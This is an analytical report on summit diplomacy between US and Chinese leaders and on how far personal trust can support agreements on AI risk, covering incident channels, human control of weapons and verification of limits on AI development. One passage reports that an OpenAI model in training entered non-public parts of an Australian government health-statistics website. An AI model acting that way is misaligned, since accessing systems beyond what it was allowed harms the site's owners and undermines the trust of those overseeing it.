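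Displays of support can also backfire. *Official Visits and Conflict* (Kodila-Tedika and Khalifa, 2021) found that visits to and from the United States were associated with more armed conflict inside the other country, especially in democracies. The paper suggests opponents come to see the government as an American stooge. But conflict also attracts visits, and the paper's statistical correction for this rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

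Photographs of a summit may matter more than the text leaders sign. The 2018 Singapore summit between Trump and Kim produced few specific commitments, but *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) found that pictures of the two men together made Americans less warlike towards North Korea. A calmer public could give a president more room to compromise, whether or not he trusts the other leader.

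### Does trust between two leaders bind their states?

Even if two leaders come to trust each other, one may soon leave office. Malis and Smith's data include 955 departures in 6,023 years of leadership, or about 16% a year. If this risk were constant and independent for each leader, two leaders who met today would have only an 18% chance of both still being in office five years later. The odds are better for two secure autocrats, but many arms agreements are meant to last longer than five years.

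Personal trust may not pass to a successor, as Bush's 1989 pause showed. A change of leader can also be dangerous in itself. *Same as the Old Boss*, a study of how leadership changes affect disputes, argues that new leaders have reason to bluff about their resolve to build a reputation. According to Binghamton University, the study examined disputes between rivals from 1918 to 2007. In democracies, the risk of escalation was higher when power had just passed to another party. In autocracies, it was higher when the new ruler had been close to the old regime.

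*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines whether frequent changes of leader make democracies' long-term promises less credible. Later research suggests that they need not, since democracies change their alliances, UN votes and sanctions less than other states do when a leader with different supporters takes over. McGillivray and Smith (2004) found that changes of leader also had little effect on democracies' trade, but the later research found that trade policy could shift in any kind of state. Overall, a democracy's institutions seem to keep its policy fairly steady, which makes the other side's trust in any one leader less important.

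There is still a case for attaching trust to individual leaders. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* presents a model in which foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but give the successor a fresh start. Citizens can then restore cooperation by removing the leader who cheated, so leaders who are easy to remove have a stronger reason to keep their word than dictators do.

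Legislatures can stop a leader from keeping a promise. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, the arms treaty he had signed with Brezhnev, and the Senate never held one. Armed forces can too, as Pakistan's did at Kargil. A ruler who controls the army and faces no independent legislature can more easily keep a promise or break it.

The leader who attends a summit sometimes doesn't control policy. In 2010 Obama met Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, eight times, more than American and Russian leaders met in any other year that Druckman and Wallensteen studied. They note that Putin, then prime minister, was arguably still the real leader. Suppose the meetings raised Obama's estimate of the probability that Medvedev was sincere from 0.30 to 0.68, while his estimate for Putin stayed at 0.30. If the two men were equally likely to control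 policy, the probability that the one in control was sincere would have been 0.49, below the trust threshold of 2/3.

Leaders who trust each other can use that trust to agree on rules that outlast them. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, agrees with Wheeler and colleagues that trust influences how much inspection each side will accept. The inspections can continue under leaders who trust each other less, as those under the INF Treaty did in 1989.

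Trust can also lead leaders to leave inspections out of a treaty. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited long-range nuclear warheads but had no inspections of its own. Trust was only one reason. Bush also wanted to keep his freedom of action. The two countries relied on inspections under an older treaty, which expired in December 2009, after Bush had left office and relations had soured. Obama and Medvedev's New START treaty, signed four months later, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. It remained in force after both presidents had left office, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

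## What have US and Chinese leaders promised each other in person, and what followed?

Outsiders can check only some of the many promises US and Chinese leaders have made at their summits. Hackers leave traces in a company's network and satellites can photograph a missile battery, but nobody outside a government can see whether a person or a machine approves its military decisions. How well the leaders kept the promises that outsiders could check is some guide to how far to rely on the rest, which include most of those about AI.

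### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

At the White House on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. That summer US officials had disclosed the theft of personnel records on about 22 million people from a government agency, and they suspected China. The pledge would not have forbidden that theft, because it did not cover ordinary spying.

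Xi made this promise under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five American companies and a trade union. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of foreigners who profited from theft by hacking. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi then sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, and the two sides did much of the bargaining before Xi arrived. Obama told reporters that the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and he did not claim to have learned anything from Xi's manner.

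In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which was tracking 72 hacking groups it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, reported that breaches by such groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, soon after the US charged the officers and while Xi was tightening his control over the armed forces. The hacking also did not stop. Another security company, CrowdStrike, detected attempts on seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first of them the next day. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

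These companies could count only the intrusions they noticed, so part of the fall may have come from hackers hiding better. Over the next few years China's civilian intelligence service took over much of the work from the armed forces, and its hackers were harder to catch. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking more than 45 companies and government agencies in association with Chinese intelligence, in a campaign that had continued into 2018. China denied the charges.

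In the model of trust, a threat could produce this pattern without either leader trusting the other. Suppose an insincere government gets 4 from exploiting its rival and 3 from mutual cooperation. If it expects a 50% chance of being caught, and sanctions would reduce its payoff by 3, exploitation is worth 2.5 on average, so it keeps its promise. If its hackers become stealthier and the chance of being caught drops to 30%, exploitation is worth 3.1 and the theft resumes. The threat of new penalties also probably meant less in 2018, because the United States had already put tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Chinese goods.

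Obama and Xi also set up twice-yearly ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases. Officials had met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced these talks with a new series, which had one round, in October 2017. The hotline is a close precedent for the AI incident channel of 2026, and the talks meant to support the hotline lasted about two years.

### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

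At the same press conference with Obama, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands. China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim all or some of these reefs and islets in the South China Sea. China had spent about two years piling sand onto seven of the reefs to turn them into islands, and it had just finished a 3,000-metre runway on one of them.

In December 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published satellite images of anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. In May 2018 CNBC reported that, according to US intelligence, China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. In March 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the region, said those three were fully militarised.

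Many American officials cite this as a clear case of Xi breaking his word to a president. The Chinese government replies that putting weapons on its own territory for defence is not militarisation. In 2016 its defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot readied when someone swaggers up to the front door. Xi had not defined militarisation, and negotiators had failed to agree on which weapons were defensive as far back as the 1932 Disarmament Conference. J. Stapleton Roy, a former US ambassador to China, has argued that Xi was making an offer that Washington failed to take up. A month after the summit, the US Navy sent a destroyer close to one of the new islands.

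Xi may therefore have meant what he said and later changed his mind. But by the summer of 2016 China was building reinforced hangars for about 70 fighter aircraft, so the planning must have started very soon after the summit, if not before it.

The same two men made both announcements on the same day, so personal trust cannot explain why commercial hacking declined for a while and construction on the islands did not. The hacking pledge described a forbidden act fairly precisely, came out of negotiations between officials, and was backed by a threat of sanctions. The statement on the Spratlys had none of these features. Bases in the South China Sea were also probably worth more to China than stolen designs, so these features may not fully explain the different outcomes.

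### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 and 2024

In August 2022, China cut off several talks with the United States, including military ones, to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, they agreed to restart military contacts, work together against fentanyl, and hold government talks on the risks of AI.

Both sides did some of what they had promised. The countries' most senior military officers spoke by video five weeks later. In September 2024 China put controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two governments took six months to arrange the AI talks and held them only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one.

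The two governments issued no joint statement after Geneva, and their separate accounts mostly covered different things. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods. That August, officials were still speaking of a second round, but none had been held when Biden left office in January 2025.

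Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China to match it, so it was a new position for Beijing. Both governments included the affirmation in their accounts of the meeting, so it is better documented than most of what leaders have said to each other about AI.

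The statement came with no inspections, and it is hard to imagine what inspectors would look at. It required little of either side, since neither is known to want a machine deciding when to start a nuclear war. The two governments may have believed each other because neither had much to gain from lying. But a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces could have made the same statement, so it is weak evidence about the plans of any government that would consider doing so.

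Friendly meetings between the leaders did not prevent later disputes over arms and trade. US and Chinese officials held a round of talks on nuclear arms control in the same month as the Woodside summit, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sixteen days after the leaders met in Lima, the United States added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist and restricted exports of the memory chips that AI systems use. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics.

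### Busan and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term at an air base in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They were trying to calm a trade dispute in which China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump rated the meeting a 12 on a scale of 0 to 10.

The two governments described the result differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China's commerce ministry announced only that it would suspend for one year the controls it had introduced that month, which left earlier ones in place. The White House also announced that China would buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year, a figure that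 China did not publish. In January 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had completed the purchases, so it apparently kept this promise, though a little late.

Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that, in return, the United States put off until 10 November 2026 a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. AI played little part in the meeting, though Xi named it as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with online fraud and infectious disease. In December Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than it could sell there before.

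Bessent thought the personal relationship between Trump and Xi mattered. In late November 2025, he said he felt "very good about" it, though the two countries would always be rivals. He expected the leaders to meet as many as four times in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year*, 2025).

Trump flew to Beijing for the first of these meetings in mid-May 2026, a month later than planned. No US president had visited China since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*, a briefing held as the visit ended, called the summit heavier on symbolism than substance. Both governments had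 so far published accounts of only the first day, so listeners had to rely on interviews with American officials for the second.

In one of those interviews, CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. There was talk of guardrails, but the leaders signed no text on AI. He said the United States could have this conversation because it was "in the lead". He may have been addressing Americans who saw talking to China as a sign of weakness, but a Chinese official could also take the remark as a warning that American interest in the talks would last only as long as the American lead.

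The friendly mood did not last through the summer. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) described a call at the end of July between Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs China's side of the trade talks. A person familiar with the call complained that China had been adopting measures that created risks for American companies for several months, and said that further escalation "will have consequences". He Lifeng complained about new American trade restrictions. In mid-September, shortly before Xi was due in Washington, Rao wrote in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks* (2026) that the two governments had used largely conciliatory language in recent weeks but that the reality had been harsher.

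### Washington, September 2026

Officials had begun the AI talks before the leaders announced them. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that the two countries would hold an AI dialogue within weeks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that they were in contact on the subject (Phoenix TV, *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, 2026). On 20 September Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent said afterwards that they had concentrated on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

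Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent had focused on creating the channel at the New York meeting. The leaders therefore approved something their officials had already worked on, as usually happens at summits, and their personal relations may have added little beyond a deadline.

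The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

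This time both governments confirmed the agreement in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Perhaps Xi only told Trump he could call it what he liked. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the White House may announce an agreement with Xi that China does not carry out.

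Two days after Xi went home, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would keep up exchanges with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva two years earlier.

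### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third meeting of the year was in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech in New York the week before, Bessent said the two presidents had formed a great friendship and that AI would be a main subject of the talks. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he wanted to build the channel for warnings and discuss standards for testing large AI models.

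The Chinese state newspaper China Daily supported the dialogue in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. On 16 November, four days after the editorial and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

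The restrictions did not visibly affect the leaders' behaviour. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi came to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They hugged at the foot of the aircraft steps. The next day Trump held out a hand to Xi on an escalator, and Xi took him lightly by the wrist and stepped up beside him. Trump called Xi "my friend" and told him that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge.

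Xi's welcome at the airport gave Trump almost no evidence of sincerity, because any host can offer one whatever he plans to do next. It does show that Xi was willing to be seen treating Trump as a friend within days of the new chip controls. He may have decided that a stable relationship mattered more than a protest, or he may have hoped that flattery would get the controls relaxed later. The warmth of the two leaders' meetings did not predict Trump's policy either. He loosened chip controls a few weeks after the friendly meeting in Busan and tightened them just before the friendlier one in Shenzhen.

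The controls did not break any promise that Trump is known to have made to Xi. But they are a better guide to the US government's intentions than the hug, because the government imposed them even though they cost American companies sales. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

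Bessent's most important claim was that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. He made it in an interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both leaders did agree to this, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said only that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The "any military decisions" wording would apply to a drone choosing a target, but the later wording might allow a general to approve an offensive and leave thousands of later choices to machines.

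The Chinese government's main account of the meeting does not support either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It presents these steps as something Xi called for, although it records agreement on other points, such as drawing up an action plan for the two countries' relationship.

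| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **Next session, as announced in September** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Agenda** | Risks and benefits; Bessent added testing before release, incident warnings and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
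| **Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen** | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

The gap has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's point in private but preferred not to publish it. Bessent may have exaggerated, since he was listing the trip's achievements. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, and the Americans may have heard it as a commitment about weapons. Carter and Begin misunderstood each other in a similar way at Camp David, even without the language barrier that Trump and Xi face.

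Until China publishes the commitment, Xi would lose little by ignoring it, because he could deny making it. Even if China did publish it, other governments could not verify that China was keeping it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is equally hard to verify, but both governments at least publicly endorsed it.

Trump has said less about controlling AI than Treasury Secretary Bessent, who announced the protocol in May, worked on the incident channel in September and reported the military agreement in November. In his speech to APEC, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people had to be careful with it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*, 2026). These remarks don't contradict a limited agreement with China, but they make it harder to tell how much of the American position would last if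 Bessent left.

Claims about the trade agreements from the same meetings are easier to check, and some of them overstated progress. In September the White House said that a new Board of Trade, which manages tariff cuts, had begun operating that week. China's commerce ministry said the board first met on 13 November, by video. Six days after that meeting, Trump said in Shenzhen that the board had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". Ng reported that the farm trade group under the board had yet to meet.

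### What exists of the AI Dialogue and incident channel

By early December 2026, it was not publicly clear whether the AI Dialogue had held its November session. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count what the leaders said in Shenzhen as the session. The White House's September wording, "by November", allows for that more easily than China's "in November".

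Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI talks and that the first round was part of the trade consultations. Both men have more authority than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024, and they talk regularly, but neither is a specialist in AI or military affairs. They also negotiate tariffs and chip sales, so either government could hold up the AI talks to gain something on trade, much as China suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan.

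Much less is known about the channel. Bessent said in his New York speech that the two countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. His wording suggests the channel was not yet working seven weeks after the leaders agreed to create it. EconoTimes found nothing in either government's public statements about who would staff it, what kind of incident would require a warning, or how the other side should respond to one.

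In June 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was training and testing entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. The published agreement between the United States and China doesn't make clear whether the United States would have had to report the intrusion if the website had been Chinese. Without a warning, a Chinese official who discovered it might have taken it for an American attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice.

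The 2015 hacking pledge had a similar problem at first. The two governments had to work out what counted as a request for help and how fast to answer it, and they had a series of ministerial meetings to do so. The AI Dialogue could serve the same purpose for the incident channel, which is one reason it matters whether the November session happened.

### The meeting expected in Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that by July the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders.

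According to Kolinichenko's *Трамп* (2026), Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi was coming and that they would meet in Miami. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump also said in a speech in Florida that he and Xi understood each other very well. Both reports rely on Trump's word and include no confirmation from Beijing.

Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting. The two governments have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, and they have not finished the tariff cuts they announced in September, which cover $30 billion of goods in each direction. In a video call on 6 November, American officials were still pressing China to carry out earlier promises and said they would assess how well it had kept to the Busan deal, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes*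 (2026). Bessent, who a year earlier had felt very good about the leaders' relationship, said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

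## How much could personal trust between leaders do about AI risk?

If Trump trusts Xi, he has less reason to worry that Xi intends to break a promise. He still has to worry whether Xi can keep it, and whether he would find out in time if a Chinese company broke it. The AI Dialogue and incident channel could lead to at least four kinds of agreement, and a leader's sincerity matters more for some than for others.

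| What the governments would agree to do | Why one leader might doubt the other | What the other's sincerity would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn each other of accidents** | He may call an attack an accident | Whether he knows what a company's model has done |
| **Keep humans in charge of weapons** | He may want weapons that react faster | Whether the humans have time to think |
| **Limit misuse by third parties** | He may keep useful software flaws to himself | Who has already downloaded a model |
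| **Slow or cap development** | He may want a decisive lead | Whether someone is training a model in secret |

### Warning each other of accidents

The best-documented precedent for the incident channel is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within a few years ordinary diplomatic messages travelled just as fast, but leaders kept using the hotline. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) asks why they did, and why a leader would believe a hotline message after doubting similar messages from ambassadors.

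Simon and Simon argue that a leader who uses the hotline invites the other to act as if they trusted each other. This trust is little more than a belief that neither side wants a nuclear war, and it lasts no longer than the crisis. But leaders can have it at once, without the long acquaintance that Wheeler's kind of bond requires. They expect it to appear only when both leaders see the situation as a crisis and their messages stay private and pass directly between them.

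President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, barely knew each other when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan in June 1967. In May Kosygin had taken five days to answer a letter from Johnson, and had blamed him in advance for anything Israel might do. Once the fighting began they exchanged 19 hotline messages in six days, and at first Kosygin stopped making threats. After an attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty, Johnson told Kosygin that the forces he was sending to the scene would only investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Like that message, the incident channel is meant to stop a sudden event from looking like an act of war.

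Kosygin did not rely on Johnson's word alone. When the Egyptian ambassador claimed that the United States was fighting on Israel's side, Kosygin replied that Johnson had personally assured him otherwise and that Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual. A Chinese official who received an assurance about a stray American AI model would likewise want evidence to check it against, such as a log of what the model had done.

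The trust between Johnson and Kosygin weakened because of a third party, Israel. Johnson had promised to work for a ceasefire, but Israel kept fighting, and by 10 June Kosygin was threatening to act alone. Much the same happened in the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, although Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had built real trust at two summits. Israel again ignored a ceasefire and the United States put its forces on alert, after which Brezhnev wrote of a "crisis of confidence". Simon and Simon partly blame delegation, because Nixon trusted Brezhnev but Henry Kissinger, who handled much of the crisis, did not. They conclude that trust is hard to transfer from one person to another.

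Two crises are not much evidence, especially since Simon and Simon deliberately chose ones that the superpowers managed successfully. Leaders who feared a nuclear war also had reason to write politely whether or not they trusted each other.

In an AI incident, a company could easily play Israel's part. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital network, and the president truthfully tells Xi that nobody in the government ordered it. If the company needs three days to stop the model, the assurance will look more like a lie each day. The AI channel also doesn't fit the hotline's conditions well. The two governments have not said what counts as a serious incident, and engineers at a private company would probably have to explain what happened, so the messages could not stay between the leaders.

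The timing of a warning could partly make up for this. A government that reports its own intrusion before the victim notices gives up a chance to spy, so its claim that the intrusion was an accident is more credible than if it had waited until the victim found out.

A channel also makes silence more suspicious. Suppose AI models carry out 100 intrusions, of which 80 are accidents and 20 are attacks. The governments responsible report 60 of the accidents and falsely report 5 of the attacks as accidents. A victim that starts out 80% confident that an intrusion was an accident should raise that to 92% if it receives a report and lower it to 57% if it hears nothing. But a government may be silent only because the company has not told it or does not know either. So for the channel to work, each government needs to hear quickly from its own companies, however well the leaders get on.

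### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) points out that when Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, neither side made its policy depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the commitment. In the model of trust, a government that would keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons whatever its rival did has a trust threshold of zero.

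Conventional weapons are harder, because waiting for a person to approve each shot could lose a battle. A government that accepted this delay would be at a disadvantage if its rival secretly did not, so doubt about the rival's sincerity is a real obstacle. That doubt is very hard to remove, because a drone that waits for approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes that equipment and finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur.

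The promise about military decisions that Bessent announced after Shenzhen would therefore need a great deal of trust. But a summit gives a leader little evidence of whether the other side will keep it, since it concerns what commanders will do in a future war. Even a sincere promise could achieve little, because an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is formally in charge but may simply be agreeing with the machine.

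### Limiting misuse by third parties

Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to use AI to attack banks or make biological weapons. The main obstacle to acting on this shared interest is that the leaders don't control many of the decisions. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Most Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and change them. Even if Xi sincerely wanted to stop terrorists from using such a model, he would have no way to recall the copies.

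American companies also make important decisions themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

The governments could still help each other by comparing how they test models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recommends starting there. They could, for example, discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem before release. He would rule out sharing specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that extract dangerous information. There is already some common ground, since a laboratory in Shanghai has developed its own tests for extreme risks and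 an Anthropic co-founder said its results were similar to his company's.

This kind of exchange needs little trust, because each side can use a better test whether or not the other does. Sharing information about a particular weakness needs more, because a government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can either warn its rival or use the flaw to spy on it. The 2015 hacking pledge did not cover ordinary spying.

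### Slowing or capping development

The leaders' sincerity would matter most in an agreement to limit AI development, because a government that slowed down alone could fall behind for good. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing their development of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the talks with China to prepare ways of verifying such an agreement.

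Missiles were easier to limit than AI models are. *What sixty years of arms control inspection data reveals* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) begins its discussion of AI governance with the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who could do their job because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. A trained AI model is a file that its owners can copy to any number of places.

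Most proposals therefore monitor the chips that train models. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the problem has two parts. Inspectors must check that known chips are doing what their owners say, and also that nobody has a large number of hidden ones. Baker and colleagues consider rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months, and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

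- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three could begin with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Interviews depend on catching staff who lie, and people are poor at spotting lies. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

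Some of that work is under way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter can reveal a forbidden training run in a data centre whose owner claims only to run finished models there. Over a long run, the method caught most of the hidden training within a day. But it works only if inspectors know about the data centre and can attach a meter.

To find hidden data centres, governments would have to rely on satellites, signs of heavy electricity use, and informants. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds them broadly similar; six include satellite surveillance. It also notes that the proposals do not assess whether these methods would still work as dangerous models need fewer chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide from a satellite, but one with a few hundred may look like an ordinary office building.

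*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes the bluntest solution. If inspectors could not be sure what some chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Checking this would be nearly as easy as counting missiles, but the shutdown would also stop any harmless work the chips were doing.

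Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers restrictions on the research itself, including secrecy about algorithms. One precedent is the American law that automatically classifies information about nuclear weapon design. Checking compliance with such a rule would mean monitoring what scientists think about and discuss, which is much harder than counting chips.

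Some sceptics reject the comparison with missiles altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, considers it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it caught up. The first point is right about AI models, but inspectors could count chips and factories. The second is a reason to doubt China's sincerity, which would matter less if inspections were good.

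### How monitoring changes the value of trust

Like the inspections under the INF Treaty, monitoring of AI could lower the trust threshold. Suppose it raised the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1.5. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sincere, cooperating would bring 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) on average and refusing would bring 2 + *p*, so the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

With monitoring, a small change in belief can matter. A government that starts with a belief of 0.30 would refuse. If its leader's good impression were as reliable as those in the experiments on lying, it would raise the belief to 0.334, just over the threshold. A conversation as informative as those before the prisoner's dilemma games would raise it to 0.37. Without monitoring, the threshold is 2/3, and neither would bring the government close to it.

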